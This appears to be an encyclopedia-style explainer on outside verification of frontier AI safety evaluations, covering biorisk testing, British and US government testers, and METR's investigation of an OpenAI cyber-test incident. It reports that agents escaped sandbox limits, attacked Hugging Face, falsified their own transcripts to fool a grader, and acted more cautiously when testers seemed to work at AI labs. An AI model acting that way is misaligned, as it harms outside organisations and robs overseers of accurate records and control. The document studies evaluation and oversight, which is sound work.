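# Third-party verification of safety evaluations for frontier AI models

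## What it means to verify an AI company's safety tests

Third-party verification of AI safety means that someone outside an AI company checks what the company claims about the dangers of its models. Most of those claims rest on safety evaluations, which test what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and some other developers run these tests on their most capable models and publish the results in a document called a model report or system card. Outsiders take part in some of the testing, mostly by invitation. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) described the arrangement as depending on companies that volunteer to work with outside testers. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside evaluators inside the frontier companies. But a few days later, Krywko's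 *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* pointed out that nobody has yet set a standard for what a rigorous audit involves.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes models up to one year behind the best. Laws usually go by training compute instead, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, written as a power of ten such as 10^26. A safety framework is the document in which a developer sets out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. In US laws and bills, that is roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures 50 or more people, or does $1 billion of property damage, though the exact wording varies. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood,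 Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had published a framework by May 2025. Frameworks are typically built around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger further duties, such as stronger safeguards, once a model reaches them.

### One claim, from test to report

Suppose a developer announces that its new model gives no meaningful help in making a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, uses almost the same words for a sample claim in its guidance on outside assessment.

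The claim would be false for the strongest current models, by at least one developer's own account. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic science background develop such weapons. By 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help such a person synthesize a known weapon. The claim fits Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, better. Anthropic described the help it would give to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons as "limited", though with some uncertainty.

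The developer first has to decide what "meaningful help" means, including whether the help is for a beginner or a trained virologist, whether it is compared with a search engine, and whether it involves a known pathogen or a new one. An outsider can check this definition before anyone runs a test by asking which scores would prove the claim wrong. It is worth checking again later, because developers can change their definitions. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that can "significantly help" threat actors to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic reports that its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold.

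The outsider next asks whether the chosen test measures a model's ability to help make a weapon or only its knowledge of biology. The easy option is a benchmark, a fixed list of questions with automatic grading. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that, in an earlier round of model reports, benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological-risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. A benchmark can show that a model knows virology, but not whether a beginner could do anything with its answers.

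Trials with human participants get closer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave some novices a language model and others only the internet, and set them eight groups of tasks relevant to biosecurity. The novices with a model were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those tasks were done on a computer, though, and hands-on laboratory studies are rare. The earlier ones were short or had ten participants or fewer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) is the largest public randomized trial of this hands-on kind. Its researchers brought in independent adjudicators and registered their statistical plan before they learned which participants had used AI. An outsider could reasonably ask a developer to do the same.

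Test results also depend on how testers set up the model. Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and the tools, memory, instructions and budget around the model are called the harness. Too little of either makes a model look safer than it is. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices often did worse with the model than it did on its own, so they were not using its full ability. Professional tests may have the same fault. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review, examines Anthropic's published evidence that this model could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel chemical or biological weapon. On one automated task, designing RNA sequences, human participants had two to three hours, while the model had a two-hour tool budget and one million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), worth about $50. The reviewers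 estimate that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. They suspect that the model could have done better, but could not tell from what Anthropic had published.

The way a test is scored can hide a difference between models even when everybody is honest. OpenAI's 2025 report on its o3 model gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59%, on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks for help with laboratory protocols that have gone wrong. A reader could easily have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this task. OpenAI had used a multiple-choice format with one right answer. SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the test, later asked both models to find every correct answer, which is harder, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests that scores on the easier format had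 hit a ceiling. In fairness to OpenAI, SecureBio published its recommended format only after the o3 report came out. The question sets also differed slightly, so the format may not explain the whole gap.

A score also needs something to stand next to. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model with other Gemini models and left out human experts. When Reed and colleagues put the experts back in, the model beat them on three tests and was plausibly level on the other three. (On one of the six the experts had taken a harder version, which flatters the model.)

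Finally, an outsider can check whether a company's conclusion follows from its test results. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic based its conclusion mostly on the judgments of experts who tried the model and assessed how much it helped them. The reviewers agreed with the conclusion, although they think that fewer than ten experts may have taken part, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons.

If the claim depends on filters that block dangerous answers, verifiers also need to check after release that the filters are on. The 133 million chats in The Next Web's headline are ones that Anthropic's contractors had while the bioweapon filters were off.

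### Why the developer's word is in doubt

The main argument for self-assessment, and a good one, is that a developer knows its own model better than anyone else does. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, argues that internal testers can access the relevant material and that the habit of testing tends to improve management. The agency considers both internal and independent assessment important, and expects internal assessment to come first in many cases. Developers also sometimes report embarrassing facts about themselves, as Anthropic did when it disclosed the missing filters.

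A company that wants to release a model also employs the people who judge whether it is too risky to release. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of a test or to sign off early. They also describe a less sinister problem, in which close-knit teams stop voicing doubts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites warnings from other industries. Volkswagen manipulated its diesel emissions tests, and Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. These analogies prove nothing about AI developers. The paper's AI examples are milder, such as companies that tried several variants of a model to get a good score on a general benchmark, or that compared their models with competitors' outdated scores. It says only that similar problems might reach safety tests in future.

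Fuller publication would help. McCaslin and colleagues created STREAM, a checklist of what reports on chemical and biological benchmarks should disclose, and Reed and colleagues graded three reports from spring 2025 against it. All three reports predate the checklist and came from companies that were already more open than most. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met in part or in full by at least one report, and no report met the other seven. None gave an example question, fully described how testers elicited the model's capabilities, or stated what results would have shown its conclusion to be wrong.

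A developer could close some of those gaps right away, but arguably should leave others open. A precise account of how testers got dangerous biological information from a model might help someone misuse it, and published test questions can end up in the training data of later models and spoil the test. McCaslin and colleagues therefore suggest that the developer show the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the report. STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could score well by thoroughly documenting a poor test.

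When an assessor sees private facts and tells the public only that things look fine, the public has to trust the assessor instead of the developer. Buck, in *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, calls this practice "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean it as an insult and is looking for a better name. It may often be the best option available, but readers then need to know what the assessor did, because "we had it independently assessed" can mean several different things.

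### Four jobs under one name

An outsider can run new tests. For the invented claim, a biosecurity group might ask the model its own unpublished questions with the safeguards off. New tests can find dangers that the developer never looked for. Brundage and colleagues note that British and American government testers found problems before release, which the developers then fixed. But new tests cannot prove that a model has no dangerous abilities. If the group finds nothing, the model may be harmless, or the group may have had only a week and a poor test harness. The model may also behave differently under test. Transluce, a nonprofit lab, reported in August 2026 that frontier models changed their behavior depending on the identity that testers presented to them, as Krywko recounts. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to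 work at an AI lab. In newer models, the displayed reasoning no longer reveals the change.

Repeating the developer's tests is a narrower form of verification. An outsider puts the same questions to the same model, or as close to it as possible, and scores the answers the same way. The Frontier Model Forum finds that replication often exposes coding errors, biased scoring, or results that change substantially with small changes in wording. It is most useful when a model has scored just below a threshold. But a replication uses the same design as the original test, so if an outsider had faithfully repeated OpenAI's single-answer virology test, o3 and o1 would presumably have tied again.

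A compliance audit checks whether the developer followed its own safety framework or the law, such as whether it ran the biology tests before release, whether the right person signed off, and whether the filter was on. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees did better work when they expected an audit, and some told reviewers about problems they had not shared with upper management. By May 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had both committed to commissioning such audits. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can now demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports, though The Next Web found that it had not done so. The main weakness of compliance audits is that a developer can pass by committing to very little.

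An adequacy assessment judges whether the developer's promises were good enough. It asks, for example, whether "no meaningful help to a beginner" is the right threshold and whether the evidence shows that the model meets it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* comes close to this kind of work. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research. Using some non-public material, it concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. This finding concerns the argument, so the risk could still be low. A reviewer with only documents also cannot see how safeguards hold up under attack, because documents describe the system that the developer meant to build. People can also reasonably disagree about what counts as good enough.

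It isn't obvious that one organization should do all of this. Buck separates generating facts from analyzing evidence and thinks the skills may be too different to combine, while Brundage and colleagues want audits that cover both. Buck seems right that the skills differ, since a virologist would be little help in reviewing sign-off records, but Brundage and colleagues answer that auditors can subcontract or form consortia. For now, developers commission only some of this work. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists independent evaluations, reviews of methodology, and probing by subject experts, but not compliance audits.

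### Who could do it

Academics usually have less financial stake in the results than anyone else in the field, and they use careful methods, but those methods take time. The laboratory trial of AI help for novices appeared in February 2026 and covered models from mid-2025, which several newer models had surpassed by then.

There are many commercial auditors, and they are used to handling confidential information. Homewood and colleagues list the Big Four accounting firms, law firms and security auditors among the candidates, and the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* counts more than 524 companies selling some form of AI assurance in Britain. Their weakness is that they can depend too heavily on a few clients. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue that way.

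Nonprofit evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio have the most specialized knowledge of dangerous capabilities, but their independence is open to question. METR acknowledges that the companies whose models it has assessed also gave it access and free tokens for its research. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk.

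Government institutes, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), don't depend on developers for income, and a few developers have let them see internal documents and models' step-by-step reasoning. But the institutes are short of staff. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire and retain enough experts to keep up with the companies, and would leave most auditing to private bodies under public supervision.

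## Government testers in Britain and the United States

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's CAISI test frontier models with developers' permission. AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and works through agreements with developers. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, is a regulator that can test models itself.

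By late October 2026, CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Its agreements predate the change.

### What the testers get, and for how long

CAISI announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026 it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

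NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements that let CAISI evaluate models before public release and continue studying them afterwards. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, which matters because testers learn little about the underlying model when their requests keep being refused. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Staff from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts.

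NIST's announcement mentions no minimum testing time and no power to delay a release. If CAISI objects to a model, it can tell the developer and the rest of the government, but any changes the developer makes would be what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements". CAISI may not be able to tell the public, because in June 2026 the administration reportedly directed it to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

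The AI Security Institute (AISI) listed its testing priorities in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025. It tests whether models help people carry out chemical, biological or cyber attacks, whether models can manipulate people's beliefs, whether they can act on their own in ways that limit human oversight, and how well their safeguards hold up.

The institute described three rounds of testing, each more expensive than the last:

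| Round | What testers do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting |
| Standard | Elicitation by hand, new attacks on safeguards, some probing by experts | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full probing by experts, sometimes trials with human participants | Several weeks |

A worrying result in one round triggers the next. If the rounds run one after another, the first two can take a month before the most informative one begins. AISI called this scheme a work in progress and its "ideal end state", so actual tests may have been more hurried. It has since released optstop, a tool that ends a test once the estimate is precise enough. This should save some time on the automated tests but not on the trials with people.

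### Testing Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and AISI used two kinds of task to test its hacking ability before deployment. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model works as an agent to find a hidden piece of data, the flag, on a target computer. A program can score this, since the model either finds the flag or doesn't. The other kind is a simulated attack with many steps, which AISI runs in practice environments called cyber ranges. These simulations are closer to what a real attacker does because the model has to link the steps together, and it can fail at that even if it is good at each step.

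*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the model continued to improve on the challenges and improved significantly on the simulated attacks. AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. AISI reported that this version did better still and was the first to complete both of its cyber ranges. Anyone who relied on the first round of results would have underestimated Mythos Preview. A test result applies only to the version tested, so an agreement that gives testers only an early version leaves them unable to test later ones.

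Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release, citing the model's hacking ability, and gave access to selected organizations so they could secure their software. AISI's results are consistent with that decision, but it isn't clear whether they influenced it. More general evidence that AISI's work improves models comes from Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release.

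Holding back a model delays wider access to similar capabilities for only a limited time. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two models that anyone can download, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI can test downloadable models without permission once they are released, but it needs their developers' cooperation to test them before then.

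CAISI worked with Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests for governments and businesses, on a chemistry benchmark called DualChem. Its 600 questions are "dual-use", meaning the answers could serve a good purpose or a bad one. Experts wrote the questions to be realistic and ambiguous rather than openly harmful, and Scale keeps them private.

Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the benchmark. FedScoop reports that they answered correctly about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67%. The results on safeguards are more useful because developers could act on them. Models usually answered questions even when they recognized them as potentially dual-use, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

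### The executive order of June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a separate route for testing. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) does not mention CAISI, and it includes the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only as someone to consult. Trump gave the main work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the agency that defends civilian government networks.

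One of their two tasks, both due within 60 days, was to develop classified benchmarks of models' hacking ability and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models cross it. Because the benchmarks cover only hacking, a model that was very good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not be covered.

The other task was to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development would be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government can also choose those partners together, to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

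Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered a week would still comply with the order. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order also states that this part does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, so it gives the NSA no way to stop the release of a model the agency finds alarming.

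It is hard to tell how much has changed since. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives August 1 as the deadline for the framework. On August 3 the White House said the framework was final, but it did not disclose the document, the metrics or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The announcement came a few weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

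The usual reasons for keeping test questions secret apply to the benchmarks but are much weaker for the framework, which presumably covers matters such as who gets access and on what terms.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes another feature of the order: the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. The paper proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors, while leaving the final decision to the agencies. These centers already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would assess. This seems a sensible fix for technical errors, but it would do less about political pressure, since the centers depend on Defense Department contracts.

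Trump then turned to private auditors. On September 29 he signed an accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It isn't legally binding, though the text allows for some of it to become law later. In early October he also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026).

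### Why AISI would not certify a model as safe

AISI wrote in *Early lessons* that the science was "too nascent" for independent tests to serve as certification, by which it meant confident assurance that a system is safe. The document includes several of the reasons.

Testers can't be sure they have seen everything a model can do. AISI tries different prompts, extra training, added tools and ways around the safeguards, but it said it was still far from able to claim it could draw out as much capability as a well-motivated attacker might. It also said somebody could manipulate a future model to fail particular tests.

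Testers often substitute a safer task for the dangerous one, since they cannot responsibly attempt, for example, a mass-casualty attack to see whether a model helps. They then have to show that the two tasks are similar enough. Coverage is also patchy. AISI found that performance could vary greatly between areas of hacking, so a low score in one is weak evidence about the others, and its expert testers usually tried each scenario only once.

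All of this weakens a reassuring result more than an alarming one. A model that completes a simulated attack from start to finish clearly can do so, but a failure is much weaker evidence that a model can't. The next checkpoint may succeed where the earlier one failed, as happened with Mythos Preview.

AISI's statement is old by the standards of this field, and tests have become much harder since, but the problem doesn't seem to have gone away. In October 2026 AISI published technical guidance on gaps in the testing of frontier models, as Daws (2026) reported in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*. A certificate could also be limited to confirming that a particular version of a model passed a named set of tests on a certain date. AISI's objection doesn't rule out such a certificate, but many people would probably still take it to mean that the model is safe.

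### Should governments do the testing?

The best argument for government testers is their access to secret information. Testers can better judge whether a model would help terrorists build a weapon if they know what such groups have tried and where they got stuck. AISI says that detailed work on how such harm could come about often requires highly sensitive information, including about the people who might cause it. Governments can't share much of this information with a private auditor, but they could give some auditors security clearances. The argument is therefore stronger for involving governments than for leaving all the testing to them.

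Governments also have duties that a private verifier doesn't. A health ministry or a cyber defense agency can prepare for a new danger even if the developer ignores the warning, so a test may be worth running even when the tester has no power over the release. But governments also have other interests in these models. Trump's order lists cultivating "America's advanced AI-enabled capabilities" among its aims, and NIST says that CAISI's agreements help the government understand international competition in AI. An official may have reasons besides caution to want early access to a model that is very good at hacking.

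Cavanaugh and Camilleri find that Britain's AISI has drawn top technical people into government on lower salaries than the private sector pays, although Brundage and colleagues doubted that most governments could hire enough experts. The American evidence on staffing is more mixed. Scale and CAISI announced their partnership in February 2025, and its first benchmark came out 20 months later. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the company had brought the expertise and capacity for building tests, while the government knew about the risks. Scale has a commercial interest in this view because building such tests is its business. Some federal proposals would go further and have the government license private verifiers.

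Competent staff can still lose control of a test. The AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately runs its cyber tests with some safety filters off and the open internet available, because a real attacker would have the same tools. On July 28, 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations.

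The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. By October 1 it could resume most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Several other organizations had similar incidents, so the problem isn't specific to governments. Any verifier that tests dangerous models with the safeguards off will need security proportionate to the risk.

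The lack of legal power caused trouble in September 2026, when Anthropic bypassed AISI for the first time by releasing Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI would not get the two companies' new models.

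The main obstacle to British testing may have been the US government rather than the companies. In October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relayed press reports that the White House was reversing a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models. If those reports are right, Britain's access depended on the US government as well as on the developers. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it would be less useful for an unreleased model that the US government didn't want to share.

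Political control also affects what the public learns. AISI has continued to publish unflattering findings. On September 28, it reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. If CAISI's reports have stopped, as Hsiao's article suggests, Americans can't compare a developer's claims with their own government's findings. CAISI's tests may still be rigorous, and officials may still act on them, but a secret test does little to help anyone outside the government verify a developer's claim. CAISI could partly fix this without revealing anything dangerous by publishing which version of a model it tested, for how long, with which safeguards removed, and whether CAISI objected to the release.

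## METR and OpenAI: an outside investigation by invitation

Private groups test unreleased models on the developer's terms, as the government institutes do. OpenAI published some of its terms in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). By default, it gives assessors a model that is public or ready for release. If a test needs more access, OpenAI may provide an early version, a version with fewer safeguards, or the model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning the model writes as it works. Before the release of GPT-5, several groups could read its chain of thought to look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

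Outsiders sometimes review an experiment because they lack the means to repeat it. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, could become if an attacker trained it further. Few organizations outside the big developers could run that experiment, so OpenAI asked assessors to criticize its method and results. It changed the training in response. It also published a list of the recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the others, which other developers could easily do too.

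Assessors sign nondisclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy before approving them. One contract excerpt defines confidential information to include the outputs of unreleased models, the assessor's own work and the terms of the contract. Another lets noncommercial researchers publish results from a publicly available version without approval. OpenAI therefore has the most control over publication before a model's release, when a worrying result would be most useful.

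OpenAI offers all its assessors compensation, in money or free use of its models, though some decline it. OpenAI says no payment depends on the results.

Cyber tests other than AISI's also got out of control. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of tests at two outside partners.

A developer could make outside checks harder to drop by promising them in its safety framework, but the frameworks are mostly vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would score 54%.

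Independent oversight was largely absent. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. These scores reflect written commitments, so a company may do more or less than its score suggests. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Vague wording is a bigger problem for a verifier, because nobody can show that a company broke its word if it wrote only that it "may consider" pausing development.

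### The incident and the seven questions

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of capture-the-flag hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. They got around both restrictions, shared their discoveries on an improvised message board, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on July 21. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

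The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR soon urged AI companies to log such incidents and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation. On July 29, METR and OpenAI agreed on terms for an investigation of this incident. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on August 26.

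The agreement contained seven questions. METR was to find out which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI also asked whether the benchmark had contributed to the behavior.

The agreement left out three questions that METR had previously argued an investigation like this should ask: whether the incident was part of a pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the planned fixes.

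OpenAI limited the inquiry to June 26 through July 13, and almost all the records METR saw came from July 7 or later. The company explained that a model first gained administrator access to a shared internal system on June 26, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on July 13. But by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May and kept attacking the company's internal network until July 19.

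In September, US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about these limits. He cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed data from only a single week. The records did cover about a week, although the official window was 18 days. Blumenthal also asked about nearly 20,000 posts that researchers had since found on an abandoned German website, where agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had apparently been communicating for weeks. METR's report does not address whether the two episodes belong to a wider pattern, because OpenAI and METR had excluded that question.

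### How METR got a fuller record

METR had little evidence at first. The visit was planned for two days, and the investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. They got about 200 more after asking, but didn't get the full set of message-board entries until late on the final day. In their first draft, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

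On August 3, METR proposed a much broader set of records. OpenAI decided to go ahead with the existing ones because collecting the rest would take substantial time, but it invited the investigators back. On this second visit, they randomly sampled 100 messages from the board. Fifteen were about the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could find the agent that wrote the message in only three of those cases. OpenAI repeated the analysis with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity, which meant that most of the attack was missing from the records METR had been working with.

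OpenAI then arranged a third visit and supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, this time chosen by a simple search whose terms METR knew. METR traced 93 of 100 newly sampled messages to the exact action that wrote them and found a likely author for six more. It estimates that its final set of about 1,300 transcripts captured just over 90% of the activity on the board.

Other investigators could copy this check, which estimates how much is missing from one set of records by comparing it with another. Both sets came from OpenAI, so the check was better suited to catching careless omissions than dishonest ones.

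The extra visits also changed the findings, because METR learned only on the third that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. If the inquiry had ended on schedule, METR would have missed this and trusted the transcripts too much. OpenAI deserves credit for supplying the data, but METR had no direct access to the company's systems and could only ask for what it needed. METR also couldn't run the internal model that had led the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, because it had locked the model away after the incident.

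### What METR found

Roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack. METR attributes much of this behavior to broken tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out the flags, but believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained improperly. OpenAI wasn't using such a check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking Hugging Face.

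In July, OpenAI said the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the benchmark, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked. METR had an AI model classify 100 agents that joined at the attack's busiest time. The model labeled about 60% as mainly wanting to understand or get at the grader, and about 30% as mainly wanting solutions or other agents' transcripts. METR had no time to inspect these labels closely, and the two motives can be hard to tell apart. In August, OpenAI still called looking up solutions a primary driver, but it also described the agents' preoccupation with the grader.

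The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and sometimes questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

METR found falsified records in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. These were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the grader. METR saw only rare and weak signs that the agents wanted to deceive people, but it couldn't rule out more serious cases, because better falsification would be harder to detect. It also couldn't explain why many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, all stopped at about the same time early on July 12.

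### The $400,000 and the choice of model

METR took no fee, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted free API credits for OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. Stan (2026) reported this figure in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, and also reported that METR's analysis model came from the same family as a model involved in the attack.

The credits weren't income. METR couldn't pay salaries with them, and they probably cost OpenAI less than their list price. They don't show that OpenAI bought a favorable report either, and much of what METR published was unflattering. (There is better evidence on how payment affects auditors, including a field trial in Gujarat.)

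The credits do show that METR needed OpenAI's help throughout the work. OpenAI also controlled how fast METR could use the models, and by the third visit it had raised the limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. A less cooperative developer could have agreed to the same seven questions and then made them impossible to answer in the time available.

METR describes another pressure, which may matter more than the credits. Its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and the investigators knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They acknowledge that this affected some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to the records would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

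OpenAI could also redact any nonpublic information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim quotations in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after feedback from the company. But OpenAI let METR describe the scope and terms of the work, which the company's 2025 contract excerpt treats as confidential. METR could also tell readers if OpenAI had removed anything important that the report didn't disclose, and it said OpenAI had not.

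The analysis model is more of a problem for the findings, because it was also one of the two models in the attack. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR left most of the reading to AI agents running on that model, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one write-up, it failed to make clear that an agent had been plainly malicious and deceptive. METR worries that such summaries made the agents look more innocent or more impressive than they were. METR never caught the model lying in its analysis, but doubts that it would have noticed.

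This doesn't make the main findings wrong. The count of tens of thousands of messages doesn't depend on a trustworthy model, and the investigators read many messages and transcript excerpts themselves. The findings about what the agents didn't do are most open to doubt, such as the conclusion that they rarely tried to deceive people, because a model that overlooked deception through error or bias would have led to the same conclusion. The investigators could have rechecked a sample with another developer's model, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system process its raw transcripts.

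### How OpenAI responded

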